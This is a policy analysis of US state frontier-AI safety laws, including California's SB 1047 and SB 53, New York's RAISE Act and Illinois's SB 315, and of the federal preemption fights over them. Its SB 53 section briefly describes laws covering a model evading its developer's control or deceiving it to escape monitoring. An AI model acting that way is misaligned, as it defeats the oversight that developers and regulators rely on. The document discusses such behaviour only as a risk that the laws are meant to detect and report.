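# The case for pursuing AI safety through US state laws

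## The state bills and the people who campaigned for them

Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have passed bills on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. The bills aim to prevent disasters on the scale of mass casualties, and they cover models mainly based on the computing power used to train them. The bills' supporters include the California state senator Scott Wiener, the New York Assembly member Alex Bores, and advocacy groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund). They argue that anyone who wants binding rules on dangerous AI should work through state legislatures, because Congress moves too slowly.

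They make three main claims, one of which is that states can pass such laws now. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that he had found "a lot more opportunity to move policy" in the states than in Washington. He pointed out that Congress had talked for years about a data privacy law without passing one, while California had passed its own.

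Another argument for state laws is that they shape national rules. Companies prefer to sell the same product everywhere, so a rule in a large enough state can change what they do across the country. Congress can also later copy a state rule that already works. Calvin thought the bill's opponents fought hard over a modest measure because they expected other states to follow California.

The advocates also say that state laws help advance international rules, but they have offered less argument for this claim. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were the three sponsors of California's first bill. When it failed, they called the result a setback "around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), because 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in the state. That explains why a California law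 would reach most of the industry, but not how it would help governments agree with one another.

Calvin said that federal rules would be "much better" than state laws and that he would welcome a national standard in place of his own bill, but he didn't expect one soon.

### Why a state can regulate AI companies

States have broad power over products sold within their borders and over liability, the rules on who pays when a product does harm. This power covers companies with no offices in the state. On 80,000 Hours, Calvin gave the example of Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small cages, including pigs raised in other states. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the measure in a close decision. Such rules still cannot be protectionist, and their burdens must be proportionate.

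If that reasoning carries over to AI, California's leverage comes more from its consumers than from the laboratories in San Francisco, and New York, Texas and Florida have leverage too. Montana has less, because a company could more easily stop selling there. But some provisions depend on location. California's labour law, for example, protects whistleblowers only if they work there.

The main limit on state AI laws is *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a federal floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a federal ceiling, which displaces them. Both California bills include a clause saying they do not apply where federal law preempts them. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have pressed the federal government to preempt them.

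### SB 1047

Wiener took up the subject after talking with people in San Francisco who worried about AI risks. He published a statement of intent in bill form and looked for organisations to help write the details. The CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) helped and became the bill's official sponsors. Calvin described the bill as a way to legally require AI companies to keep promises they had already made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

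The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. No model at the time met both tests. Legislators amended the bill to add the cost test after critics warned that it would cover startups. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would also count as a developer.

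Before training began, a developer had to write and publish a *safety framework* (the bill's term was "safety and security protocol"), a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The developer also had to protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy it controlled, but not of copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, it had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

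The bill also barred the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

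The standard for developers was "reasonable care", a phrase from ordinary negligence law. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety framework, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' frameworks. Calvin stressed that this was not strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm however careful it had been. The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

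The hardest disagreement concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company might find in testing that its model can attack infrastructure, add a guardrail, and release the model anyway. Someone else might then remove the guardrail at little cost and cause a catastrophe. Calvin thought the company should be held responsible for misuse it could so easily foresee. Critics replied that such a duty would discourage open releases, on which many smaller developers build. He granted that they could object in good faith, but noted that the bill did not cover models costing less than $100 million, which were improving every year.

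The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did the service workers' union SEIU and the startups Imbue and Notion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was perhaps the loudest opponent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, Google and the trade association TechNet also opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who wanted the federal government to handle the matter and cited a letter against the bill by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The AI company Anthropic stayed neutral and offered to support the bill if it was amended.

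Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. The largest cut was the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. Anthropic doubted that the state could find the money and technical staff for it, and California already had a large budget deficit. The final text kept only a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose approval the state would need to update the computing thresholds. Wiener also dropped a requirement that developers make their filings under penalty of perjury. At least one change made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed that audits begin in 2028, and the final bill moved them up to 2026.

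Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the size threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing a trivial job would face the same standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

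Newsom's complaint about use is a poor fit for the bill's purpose, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it runs. His complaint about size did not last, since the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models. He did not object to state action itself. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

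### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The leaders of the resulting working group were Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, the scientist whose letter Pelosi had cited. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill. The report's theme was "trust but verify", and the group found growing evidence of risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

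Wiener built SB 53 on that report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a letter from the bill's supporters that matches four recommendations to four parts of the bill:

- Developers should disclose how they manage severe risks.
- They should publish the results of risk assessments made before release.
- They should have to report serious incidents, while members of the public may do so voluntarily.
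- Whistleblowers should have protection even when the danger they report breaks no existing law.

This bill passed much more easily. The Senate approved an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the floor analysis records an Assembly vote of 45 to 7 in September. Economic Security California Action and Encode were again sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund. Labour federations, the California Democratic Party and the University of California supported the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups stayed opposed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that the reports could expose business secrets. It also criticized a $100 million cost threshold that is not in the final text.

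Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves the main duties for a *large frontier developer*, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models and manages risks from models used inside the company. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

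The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

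Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The list of incidents is narrower than SB 1047's. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 required a report if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

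Employees who assess or manage such risks may report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. SB 1047 had also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and reasonable-care standard. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement for outside audits of whether developers followed their frameworks, but they removed it before the bill reached Newsom. On outside evaluators, the enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use them. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the Legislature enacts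 them.

### The RAISE Act

In New York, Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Encode also campaigned for the bill.

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including thefts and failures of control that hurt nobody but were evidence of increased risk. Penalties were up to $10 million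 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as under SB 1047 for a $100 million training run.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace it. New York governors often make such changes through a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that rewrites a law just signed. Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

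The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment repeals the June text and replaces it with most of SB 53, down to the wording of the definitions. It removes the release ban and the separate duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, and it lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The harm threshold drops to more than 50 people, which widens the law slightly. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reports, but the deadline now applies to California's narrower list of incidents. The amendment also creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which has no equivalent in California. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work, and it can write further reporting rules. California's law did become a model for another state, but adopting it weakened a stricter bill that New York's legislature had already passed.

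Published accounts of the act disagree on whether it requires audits and when it takes effect. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the duties and gives a start date of July 1, 2027. Neither the June text nor the amendment requires audits, and the amendment sets the start date at January 1, 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird gives March 19, 2026. That date was correct for the text Hochul first signed, which was to take effect after 90 days, but the amendment replaced it.

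New York has been preparing for the January start. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and the oversight office opened registration (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

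The table gives SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it, SB 53 as Newsom signed it and RAISE as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety framework, shutdown capability, reasonable care, yearly audit, 72-hour incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | Safety framework, transparency reports, 15-day incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, registration |
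| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages also possible | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration |
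| Status | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

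## Whether state laws can be passed now, and whether they are strong enough

States can pass laws on frontier models. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had done so, while the federal government still had no binding rules for these models. It is less clear that the state laws are worth the effort, because legislators in California and New York gave up their strongest provisions.

### The argument for acting now

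One argument for state laws is that states act faster than Congress, which often stalls, as it did on data privacy. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047 went through California's legislature in about a year. He thought that legislators who waited until the danger was obvious would act too late, and that a law written after a catastrophe would probably be cruder and harder on companies.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, expected that if a modest bill like RAISE failed, the result would be a worse law or no law. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and is sceptical of AI regulation in general. He was puzzled by writers who agreed that AI could kill thousands of people and that the risk called for targeted laws, but then opposed each targeted bill. He thought they were comparing real bills with an ideal federal law that nobody was offering.

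He saw little chance of a federal safety law under President Trump, who had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI even though the order contained no substantive safety mandates. Vice President Vance had said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

A year later, that forecast had mostly held. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help. The White House then considered requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. But the executive order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

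### Weighing a state law against a better federal one

Salib describes his reasoning as maximising expected value but gives no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a good federal law would provide 100 units of protection and the state bill on offer would provide 40. Suppose also that if advocates reject the state bill, there is a 10% chance that Congress passes the good law. Waiting is then worth an expected 10 units.

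Passing the state bill is worth 40 even if it eliminates any chance of a federal law. If it leaves the chance of a federal law at 10%, passing it is worth 46, because there is a 10% chance that the federal law replaces it and provides 100, and a 90% chance that the state law stands and provides 40.

More generally, let *F* be the value of the federal law and *S* the value of the state law. Let *p* be the chance that the federal law passes if advocates wait, and *q* the chance that it passes once a state has acted. Waiting is worth *pF*, and acting first is worth *qF* + (1 − *q*)*S*. If *p* is less than *S*/*F*, which is 40% in this example, acting first is better for any *q*.

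| Worth of state law (*S*) | Chance of federal law if advocates wait (*p*) | Chance after a state acts (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of acting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 46 |
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 70% | 30% | 70 | 58 |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 10 | 9.75 |

Salib's case depends mostly on *p*. He thinks Congress is very unlikely to act soon. He also says four years is "an eternity" in AI, so a late federal law would be worth less than 100. Waiting is better in the third row because Congress was likely to act and the state law put it off.

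In the last row, Congress is as unlikely to act as Salib supposes, but the state law does so little good that even a small drop in the chance of a federal law outweighs it. This case is harder for Salib to answer, because he was defending RAISE as it stood in June 2025, before Hochul's amendment removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The numbers also leave out the possibility that Congress cancels a state law without replacing it.

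### Objections to state lawmaking

Salib aimed his article at three AI policy writers he respects, Dean Ball, Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, who all supported a ban on state AI laws. By Salib's account, Frazier objected that RAISE used unclear terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and that its penalties might be too small for large companies and too big for small ones. Frazier also thought New York's attorney general would have too few resources and might use them badly, and he doubted there were enough independent auditors.

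Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar complaints about SB 1047. They also worried that one state's view of how much risk to accept "may not be representative of the country as a whole".

Salib replies that most of these objections would count against any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets. A flexible standard can be an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. He also points out that the sponsors had tried to address the critics' concerns. Both bills applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training, and neither let private parties sue. The sponsors of SB 1047 had also narrowed its definition of harm to exclude cases where a model only repeated information available elsewhere.

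This works well against the complaint about vague terms but less well against the complaint about expertise, since a federal agency could more easily hire specialists. Calvin himself saw "some fair points" in Anthropic's doubts that California could staff a new regulator, and New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

The objection that one state would impose its preferences about risk on the whole country is also specific to state laws. Salib answers that RAISE and SB 1047 let companies choose their own safety measures, so a state would impose few of its own preferences. That is only partly true of SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A California court could have ended up deciding whether people in Ohio got a new model. The objection mostly doesn't apply to SB 53, which has no such ban, but the lack of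 a ban also means that SB 53 does less to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the enacted laws leave out

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. The law requires companies to keep their own commitments but sets no standard for them. In ARI's reading, a company could publish a framework saying "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. If a company found that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

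ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It expects the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, and therefore to catch only fairly egregious cases. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Some of ARI's criticisms apply more to a federal copy of SB 53 than to the law itself. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to update the definitions because Congress can take years to amend a law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can more easily fix an outdated threshold. But the lack of any minimum standard is as much a problem in SB 53 as it would be in a federal copy.

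CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments, and found that the most demanding proposals had failed while those close to existing industry practice had become law. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, for example, is absent from the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

AI companies' existing safety practices set a low standard. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law can improve on this by making it harder for companies to abandon their promises, which was Calvin's original aim. But he also warned in 2024 that companies asking for regulation often want the government to require what they already do and let them "self-certify" their compliance. SB 53 comes close to this because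 it does not require audits.

The laws may also cover few models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is enough for the strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act but not for the state laws. These are estimates, and the real number may be higher because developers often keep their training figures private.

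### Whether weak laws get stronger

Supporters of a modest law can reply that legislators will strengthen it later, and the best evidence for this is from Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it adds a yearly *third-party audit*, in which an outside body checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework and the law.

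From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls, explains each departure from the law and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

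Illinois's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and skipping an audit counts as a violation. Whistleblower protections start in January 2027, a year before developers must undergo audits and publish a framework. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a company may follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

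The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to The X Radio. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, and the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (quoted in the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*).

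Most of the opposition concerned the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, the Daily Herald reported. The trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Capitol Wolf, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

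Legislators then added qualifications for auditors and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. Another critic complained that Illinois had broken a principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

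The amendments addressed Curran's point better than Linero's. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, but not whether a promise to "consider" outside advice means anything. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but also says that several companies' frameworks are too vague to audit meaningfully. The audit also doesn't judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Illinois has therefore addressed ARI's complaint about checking compliance, but not its complaint that the law sets no minimum standard.

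The audits will also start late. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. If Salib is right that four years is an eternity in AI, two years is a long time to wait for outside checks.

By September 9, 2026, California's legislature had sent Newsom SB 813, which requires independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, legislators had cut outside audits from SB 53. OpenAI endorsed both new bills on September 9, along with AB 1864, which deals with AI-assisted biological threats, and a child safety bill, according to Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*. Passing SB 813 and AB 1405 is weaker evidence than a signed law, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

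RAISE is a counterexample, since it got weaker. Two of the largest AI companies supported the Illinois audits, and nobody has yet shown that a state can add a requirement that those companies oppose.

### Whether campaigns use up political support

On 80,000 Hours, the host Luisa Rodriguez asked Calvin whether the campaign for SB 1047 was using up limited political will on a bill that might look wrong within a year. Calvin was unsure, but thought political capital was "more like a muscle that you build". The campaign had won allies, such as the union SEIU, who would still be there for the next bill. He gave the example of Wiener's bill to make car break-ins easier to prosecute, which took at least three attempts to pass. He admitted that the opponents of SB 1047 were building strength too.

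Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have grown. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, each gave the network $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

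Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about 42% of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second in the June 2026 Democratic primary.

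The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores had more outside money behind him than against him, though a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might still see Bores's loss as a warning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). A losing candidate has reason to say this, but the networks did become more cautious afterwards. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

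Leading the Future also lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The network finished the midterms with just over $20 million. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that much of the public anger about AI concerned data centers, so the losses don't show that voters care about safety frameworks.

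Illinois is better evidence for Calvin's view. Only five legislators there voted against SB 315, a frontier AI law, two years after the fight over SB 1047 and less than a year after Leading the Future launched. But SB 315 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, which may be why its supporters won so easily.

Wiener won his race for Congress, leading Connie Chan by 55.5% to 44.5% when she conceded on November 4 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). He will take the seat of Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 and endorsed Chan. Public First's affiliated group reportedly put another $3 million toward supporting him in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Two hard-fought AI bills did not keep Wiener from winning, though both candidates wanted to rein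 in AI, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation.

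## Whether state laws shape national rules or provoke Congress to override them

A state law on frontier models could affect the rest of the country if companies follow it everywhere, other states copy it, or Congress makes it federal law. Companies and other states have followed California's SB 53 so far, though it requires little. Members of Congress have also copied its wording, but into bills that would stop states from enforcing their own versions. None of those bills had passed by the end of November 2026.

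### Following one state's rules everywhere

On 80,000 Hours, Calvin illustrated California's market power with Proposition 12, the state's ban on pork from tightly caged pigs. Pork producers challenged the ban and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

The producers relied on the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. It bars states from burdening that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) explains that a state may not favour its own businesses over those from other states, place burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits, or control business that takes place entirely outside its borders.

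The majority in *Ross* found that Proposition 12 did not burden trade enough to break these rules. Producers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. They could also pass some of the cost to customers. Four justices dissented, citing a 9.2% rise in costs and the effects on farmers who might never sell in California. Six justices wanted to keep the test for excessive burdens, so opponents of state AI laws can still use it.

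Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, argue that many AI developers don't have the choices that pork producers had. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop someone from deploying it in New York, even if its terms forbid that. Startups can't easily pass on their costs. A state might also end up regulating safety work that people in Seattle or Austin do for a company based in that state. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales outside the state.

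They published their article before Newsom signed SB 53. In it, they criticized the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a California bill on biased automated decisions and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Their complaint about startups is weak when applied to the frontier laws now in place, because the main duties in those laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

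They also note that the federal appeals court covering California has found that disclosure rules for social media companies comparable to SB 53's violate the First Amendment. That finding is more of a threat to SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure rules.

Disclosure requirements are also the state rules that most easily reach the whole country. A producer can sell different pork in California and Ohio, but once a company publishes a safety framework online, people in Ohio can read it too. The framework may still be poor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" document that describes its practices only in general terms.

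A ban on unsafe releases would be a harder test of California's market power, because a company might have to choose between changing its model for everyone and withholding it from Californians. No state has yet forced a company to make that choice.

### Copying between states, and OpenAI's change of approach

New York rewrote RAISE to match SB 53, and Illinois copied most of SB 53 and added audits. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to preempt state AI laws, but it now encourages such copying. By July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was promoting what the company calls "reverse federalism".

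If enough states pass matching laws, those laws can become a *de facto national standard*, which companies follow across the country although only some states require it. Congress can then write that standard into federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says states should agree on three requirements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that going further risks "policy creep", and he wants states to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews of models to federal experts.

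OpenAI may have changed its method more than its aim. It wanted a single national rulebook in 2025 and still does, but it now accepts that the states will write part of it. Calvin thought SB 1047's opponents feared that the bill would be copied, but for OpenAI, copying has become a way to keep states from passing stricter laws.

The company's support could mean that the laws are sensible or only that they are cheap to follow. CSIS found that only bills close to industry practice became law, which suggests that they are cheap. Audits are an exception, since they add a real cost and trade associations for other technology companies opposed them in Illinois. But a large company can afford an auditor and may save money if other states adopt the same rules.

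A company would give better evidence that it accepts real limits by supporting a rule that could stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's federal blueprint calls for the government to lead testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appears to be a critique of that blueprint, describes a plan in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may release a model if CAISI misses a deadline.

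### What the federal government has tried

Federal action on state AI laws has changed course several times since 2025:

- July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year *moratorium* on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had championed it, according to the Center for American Progress.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.
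- March 20, 2026: The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.
- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.
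- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has narrower preemption. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators were working on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, reported Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
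- November 19, 2026: Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws standing. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy also put forward a proposal that would keep stricter state laws.

The moratorium proposed in 2025 was the outcome state advocates had most reason to fear, because it would have cancelled state laws and, in Bullock's words, "replaced them with essentially nothing". Only one senator voted to keep it.

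The executive order has been less decisive than it sounded. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC makes the same objection to the FTC's statement. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

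Federal pressure may have worked in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. But the governor had wanted major changes since he signed the original, so the lawsuits may only have helped him get them. The administration has also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier AI law despite the federal pressure.

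### What would happen to Illinois's audit

Whether federal adoption helps depends on what the federal law requires and whether states can still require more. Illinois's yearly audit requirement is a useful test because California's SB 53 doesn't have one.

If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law but let states impose stricter rules, Illinois could still enforce its audit requirement, and anyone in the country could read the redacted reports. If the federal law barred stricter state rules, Illinois could no longer enforce that requirement. Developers would still have to publish a safety framework, but no law in the country would require them to let an outsider check whether they followed it.

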